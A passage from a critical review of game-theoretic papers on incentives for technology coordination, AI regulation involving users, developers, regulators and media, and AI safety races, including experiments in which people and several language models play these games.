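Han's earlier model already has a budget per head and a share for participation, although Ogbo and colleagues write that it overlooks budget constraints. The main addition in their 2025 paper is the anti-coordination game.

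### Which game is the easy one?

The 2025 paper uses the same two games, again mostly with α = 0.5. Joining costs 1, which the two partners share. Without any incentives, the payoffs are:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, both choose H | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 each | 1 each |
| One takes H and does not pay | 4.5 for the cheat, 0.5 for its partner | 1.5 for the cheat, 0.5 for its partner |
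| Both take H despite the agreement | 1.5 each | 0 each |

Keeping an agreement is worth an extra 0.5 to each firm in both games, but a firm that cheats an honest partner gains an extra 2 in Game 1 and only 0.5 in Game 2. For honest firms to be risk-dominant over these cheating firms, the compliance budget, (1 − γ)u, has to be above 1.5 in Game 1, while any positive amount is enough in Game 2.

Yet Ogbo and colleagues describe Game 1 as the setting where incentives to coordinate are "naturally strong". The label seems to come from the first paper, which called the same game the easy one. It made some sense for groups, because with five firms and μ = 2, proposers can bear an arrangement cost of 1.05 in Game 1 but only 0.79 in Game 2. But Game 1 is harder than Game 2 for two firms that may cheat each other.

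Reading the games this way round makes the results easier to understand. With a budget of u = 1, coordination in Game 1 stays low however the institution divides the money. Ogbo and colleagues infer that shifting money to participation gives little advantage where conditions already favour coordination. But if conditions were favourable, coordination should be high. More likely, the budget is too small because restraining cheats takes 1.5. In Game 2, where much less is needed, rewards keep coordination close to its maximum until γ passes 0.9.

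### Do rewards always do better?

According to the abstract, rewards "consistently" produce more coordination than punishments. This is true in both games at every budget tested when the institution spends nothing on participation (γ = 0). Rewards also lead across most levels of market competition, and by more when firms copy high earners more readily.

Once some of the money goes to participation, the results are mixed. Coordination is measured as a share of time, from 0 to 1. In Game 2, rewards lead by as much as 0.31, at u ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 0.1, but punishment leads by 0.11 at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.6. In Game 1, punishment usually does better. Its lead reaches about 0.075, at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.3, while the largest lead Ogbo and colleagues report for rewards is 0.015. The differences in Game 1 are small, and neither scheme achieves much there, but they do not fit the word "consistently".

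The payoffs may explain why punishment outperforms reward in Game 1. Payments for joining also go to firms that intend to cheat. At u = 0.9, these payments make cheats risk-dominant over refusers once γ exceeds about 0.28 if the rest of the budget is spent on rewards, but only above about 0.52 if it is spent on fines. Populations usually escape a period of cheating through refusers, who earn more than cheats that keep meeting each other. Honest committers can then displace the refusers. Rewards at γ ≈ 0.3 make it harder for refusers to replace cheats.

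Ogbo and colleagues also conclude that coordination peaks when enough of the budget goes to encouraging participation. But under rewards in Game 1, coordination falls steadily as this share (γ) rises, so the best share is zero.

Cost is another reason to be cautious about preferring rewards. When every firm complies, an institution that punishes has nobody to fine, but one that rewards has to keep paying everyone. At u = 1, it pays each firm 1 to secure an agreement that improves the firm's position by 0.5. The payment is a transfer, not a waste, but somebody has to fund it. Han noted in the earlier paper that rewards may become more expensive when compliance is common. The 2025 comparison gives both schemes the same nominal budget and measures coordination, but not the institution's actual spending.

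The paper's evidence from real markets is less relevant to its model than it looks. Ogbo and colleagues cite studies from Ghana and Pakistan in which financial support helped a technology to spread. In Pakistan, a subsidy for mechanised cutting made early adoption cheaper for firms in a manufacturing cluster, and worked best when neighbouring firms adopted together. These firms benefited from making the same choice, whereas a successful agreement in the model leaves one firm in every pair with the conventional technology.

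### What carries over to AI safety

The 2020 preprint names a technological innovation race as a problem for future work and cites the Han group's race model. In both lines of research, strategies spread by imitation, players can refuse an agreement, and joining an agreement and keeping it are separate decisions.

The lesson about participation payments probably applies to AI safety pledges too. A government might offer benefits, such as easier access to public contracts, to any AI company that signs a pledge. If it then did little to check compliance, the benefits would attract companies that had no intention of keeping the pledge.

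Ogbo's technology games differ from the AI race models in many other ways. Her firms are not racing for a prize, neither technology carries a risk of disaster, and no firm decides how much care to take. Under a good agreement her firms take different roles, whereas a safety pledge commits every team to the same one. Compensation is central to her first paper but has no obvious place between identical teams that all promise to play SAFE. It might matter in a race between a leader and a laggard, since they would give up different amounts by slowing down, but her models do not cover that case.

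In the race's worked example, UNSAFE has a higher payoff than SAFE whatever the rival does. The same is true of H in Game 1, where the advantage of rewards mostly disappears, so the result about rewards needs particular care. Han's Prisoner's Dilemma is a closer match because it has exactly the same structure as the worked example, and rewards did do better there, but only with a sufficient budget. In Han's model, the compliance budget must exceed half the difference between the total payoffs of cheats and honest players, where each total adds the payoffs against both types. With the race's payoffs of 61, 51, 30.8 and 0.6, that threshold is about 20 per team per round, or roughly 40% of what a safe team earns.

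That sum would also grow with the prize, since the prize makes up nearly all of those payoffs. Ogbo's institution adds or subtracts money, so a budget that is large enough for a small market could have little effect in a race for a very large one. Sanctions in the race model instead reduce a team's speed, and slowing an unsafe team by a given amount cuts its earnings per round by the same proportion whether the prize is 10,000 or 10 million.

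## Later models of AI regulation and tests on people and language models

In the models so far, the institution responsible for punishments or payments always carries them out. Three later papers give regulators their own costs and rewards and add users and, eventually, the media. Ogbo co-authored all three, which came out of an AI governance workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute. The papers have 11, 18 and 18 authors. Two list them alphabetically, and the third marks five people as joint first or last authors, but not Ogbo, so readers can't tell from the author lists what she contributed.

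### Why would a regulator regulate?

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three populations whose members meet in threes: one user, one developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system. The developer makes it safe, at an extra cost, or unsafe. The regulator is strict, which also costs money, or lax. Each population imitates only its own members. In the simulations with cheap regulation, the payoffs are:

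| If the user adopts | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, strict regulator | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe AI, lax regulator | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe AI, strict regulator | less than 4, perhaps below zero | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe AI, lax regulator | less than 4, perhaps below zero | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and a strict regulator still pay their costs of 0.5.

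A lax regulator always does better in this table, so regulators become lax and developers become unsafe. Users then adopt AI only if unsafe AI is still of some use to them. Raising the fine makes no difference, because no regulators who would impose it remain.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In one, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. With these payoffs, a payment above 1 makes it worthwhile for regulators to be strict when developers are unsafe. But once developers become safe, there is nobody to catch, so regulators relax and unsafe development returns. In one of the paper's examples, this cycle repeats indefinitely. According to the paper's equations, an average of two-thirds of developers are safe and one-third of regulators are strict over the cycle. The average share of safe developers depends only on the regulators' costs and payments, so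 a heavier fine would not raise it, but would reduce the share of strict regulators needed to maintain it.

In the other remedy, users can see a regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator is strict, so a regulator that relaxes saves 0.5 but loses 4 in funding. Safe, widely adopted AI is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of regulating. Cautious users can become common by chance, because a cautious user who meets a lax regulator earns nothing, exactly like a user who never adopts. The safety pledge spreads among refusers in much the same way.

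This remedy fails when regulating costs 5, because the regulator gains only 4 from adoption. It can even backfire if unsafe AI is still mildly useful, because cautious users go without it and gain nothing in return. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI, subsidise promising evaluators and help users find out which systems have undergone effective regulation.

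The success of cautious users depends heavily on the model's assumption that regulators are funded only when people adopt AI. An agency with a fixed budget would lose no funding if users stopped adopting AI, so their caution would give it no financial reason to regulate well. The assumption fits private auditors better, but the model leaves out that auditors paid by developers may be tempted to please them.

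### Journalists as inspectors

Users also need some way of learning which regulators are strict. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth population, the "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders, who look after their own interests too. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate and then always gives correct advice. One that guesses is wrong with probability p_w. Correct advice earns a reputational benefit b_I, and wrong advice costs c_w. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

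p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

In the simulations, guesses are wrong half the time. If wrong advice subtracts 1 from the payoff, an investigation that subtracts 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive b_I, while one that subtracts 5 is worthwhile only if b_I is above 9.

When commentators investigate regulators, safe development still requires a fine larger than the cost of safety and funding larger than the cost of regulating. When they investigate developers, it requires only that a developer's sales be worth more than the cost of safety, even if regulators are lax. (The paper's list of stable outcomes mistakenly assigns this result to the case with unsafe developers and strict regulators, but its stability table supports the version given here.) The press is so effective in this model because a developer it exposes loses all its sales, worth 4, whereas a regulator's fine is only 1.5.

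Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can serve as "soft" regulation where formal regulation is missing, if investigating doesn't take too many resources. They recommend more transparency from developers, regulators and AI systems.

The model probably makes honest reporting look more durable than it is. In the model, a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, even when every developer is safe. In reality, a journalist could call every product safe without investigating, and would then be right. Once investigation had succeeded in making developers safe, journalists would no longer benefit from it, and the cycle that occurs with rewarded regulators would start again among journalists.

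In all these models, trust is a single decision to adopt. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking less often during a repeated relationship. Ogbo is one of six joint first authors among the paper's 24 authors, her most prominent credit on an AI governance paper.

In a ten-round example, an unsafe developer that meets a user who checks every time makes one sale and then loses the customer. It earns at most 0.4 per round, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer. But once all developers are safe, users can save money by skipping the checks, and then only the fine deters unsafe development. Safe, universally adopted AI is therefore stable only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. With a smaller fine, cheap checking can still keep developers safe. As checking becomes more expensive, the simulated populations first swing between safe and unsafe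 AI and then settle on unsafe AI that nobody adopts.

### Language models in the regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had large language models play the roles of user, developer and regulator. Each game used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large for all three roles. The players could not communicate, and each game lasted one round or ten. The payoffs came from the 2024 paper, so the results can be compared with its evolutionary predictions.

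In one-round games with cautious users, theory predicts adoption and safe development when regulating is cheap, and no adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation when it is expensive. GPT-4o matched the prediction when regulating was cheap but remained fairly trusting and compliant when it was expensive. Mistral Large produced no adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation in both cases, so it matched the theory only when regulating was expensive.

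The language models also departed from the theory when users could not see the regulator's reputation. The theory usually predicts that users adopt while developers are unsafe and regulators lax. GPT-4o, playing users, mostly refused to adopt. Mistral Large tended to cooperate in all three roles, even when regulating was expensive.

Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative and the users it played remained distrustful, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell and then recovered.

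Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with public attitudes absorbed in training. They advise keeping the costs of regulation manageable and warn against automating governance. The warning has better support than the advice. Two models disagreed about whether cautious users help or hurt, so neither is a reliable guide to what people would do.

The prompt may also matter. Balabanova and colleagues ran a four-role version with the same two language models and published their prompt. Its story gives the regulator a choice between trusting developers and verifying their systems, in that order. The options are then labeled A and B, but judging by the payoffs, A is verifying. The options for developers and users are reversed in the same way, and the prompt never defines the letters. This wouldn't affect a player that used only the payoffs, but one that relied on the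 story could easily pick the wrong letter.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and Han, tests people in the original race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. Choosing SAFE moved a company forward by one step and choosing UNSAFE by 1.5. Every race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was about nine rounds.

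Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

On average, people played UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gamble, would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% condition only after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

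The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a person's choice. In the simpler analyses, the odds of playing UNSAFE more than doubled after the rival had played it.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain than the finding that people match a rival's shortcuts. If both players had just played SAFE, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to UNSAFE. This was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). The estimate was reversed after a person's own UNSAFE move, with those ahead slightly more likely to play UNSAFE again. All these analyses were exploratory.

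Many people in the experiment also opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. The older race models lack this strategy, and conditional teams in the 2020 model always open with SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore built an evolutionary model with four strategies, two that always play SAFE or always play UNSAFE, and two that open with SAFE or UNSAFE and then copy the rival's last move. To fit the data, they had to add a lot of noise by making imitation depend much less on earnings (β = 0.01 instead of 2) and setting a higher mutation rate.

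### Language models in the same race

With the stronger β, that model predicts that unsafe play will drop sharply, from 99.2% at the lowest risk and 98.0% at the middle level to 1.9% at the highest. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared these figures with the play of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Qwen never played UNSAFE at any level of risk when the scenario was about technology, but its unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33% when they told the same game through other stories.

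Pham and colleagues call this "a boundary rather than a failed equilibrium test". The evolutionary model describes strategies that spread by imitation, whereas Qwen only answered prompts, with no copying or selection between strategies. The mismatch therefore limits where the prediction applies but does not contradict it. It also shows that the payoffs alone are not enough to produce the predicted behaviour in every player.

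Qwen's results may be weak evidence about strategy. In a separate comprehension test, it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

Seven other models provide a more useful comparison. Over the first five rounds, UNSAFE made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, but they varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play and found all eleven among people, while most of the models kept to a few.

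Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp change the theory predicts. It nearly always played UNSAFE at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. But it averaged 33% UNSAFE play overall, which suggests that it was also mostly safe at the middle level, where the theory predicts almost universal unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The 2020 model predicts that more competitors make safety harder to sustain, but GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players.

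### Without a single winner, and with foresight

The multi-party models partly address the objection that the group's work assumes a winner-takes-all race. They contain no prize, and one developer's sales do not depend on what other developers do. Even without a race, unsafe development takes over when nobody checks, because safety costs money.

The fine needed to deter unsafe development looks much smaller without a race, however. In the regulation model, it only has to exceed the 0.5 that safety costs, which is a seventh of what a safe developer earns. The corresponding figure in the race model's worked example was about two-fifths. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. Its small fine is therefore a poor guide to what would deter a company that expected to win a large market by cutting corners.

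The newer models also include more of the society around the developers. They count harm to users, which partly answers the criticism about whose welfare matters, but they still leave out people who never use the product, whom an unsafe system could also hurt. Users cannot choose between rival developers, so no company can attract customers by being safer, and developers cannot move to a country with laxer rules. Alalawi and colleagues suggest adding both options as extensions.

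Another objection is that the players in these models imitate one another instead of looking ahead, but the general worry about races does not depend on imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several economic models of technology races, including a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which strategic competition can also create incentives for risky deployment.

Foresight changes the prediction that unsafe play almost disappears at the highest risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays SAFE. Playing SAFE throughout earns 59. A single UNSAFE move is worth about 99, because it wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

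A player can also exploit a rival that copies the player's last move, though this is harder. A player who stays safe for four rounds and then plays UNSAFE until the end remains half a step ahead, and expects about 64 instead of 59. Neither plan is among the four strategies in the evolutionary model, so the predicted 1.9% depends on leaving them out. Some of the unsafe play that the fitted model treats as noise may have been calculated.

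The results about regulation change less when players look ahead. When users are cautious and regulating is cheap, a user who alone stopped adopting would lose 4, a developer who alone became unsafe would lose 1, and a regulator who alone became lax would lose 3.5, so players who look ahead have no reason to leave the safe outcome. If users always adopt and the government pays regulators for catching offenders, foresight does not eliminate unsafe development. In the example with the endless cycle, the equilibrium for players who look ahead is for each developer to be safe with probability two-thirds and each regulator to be strict with probability one-third, the same as the averages over the cycle.
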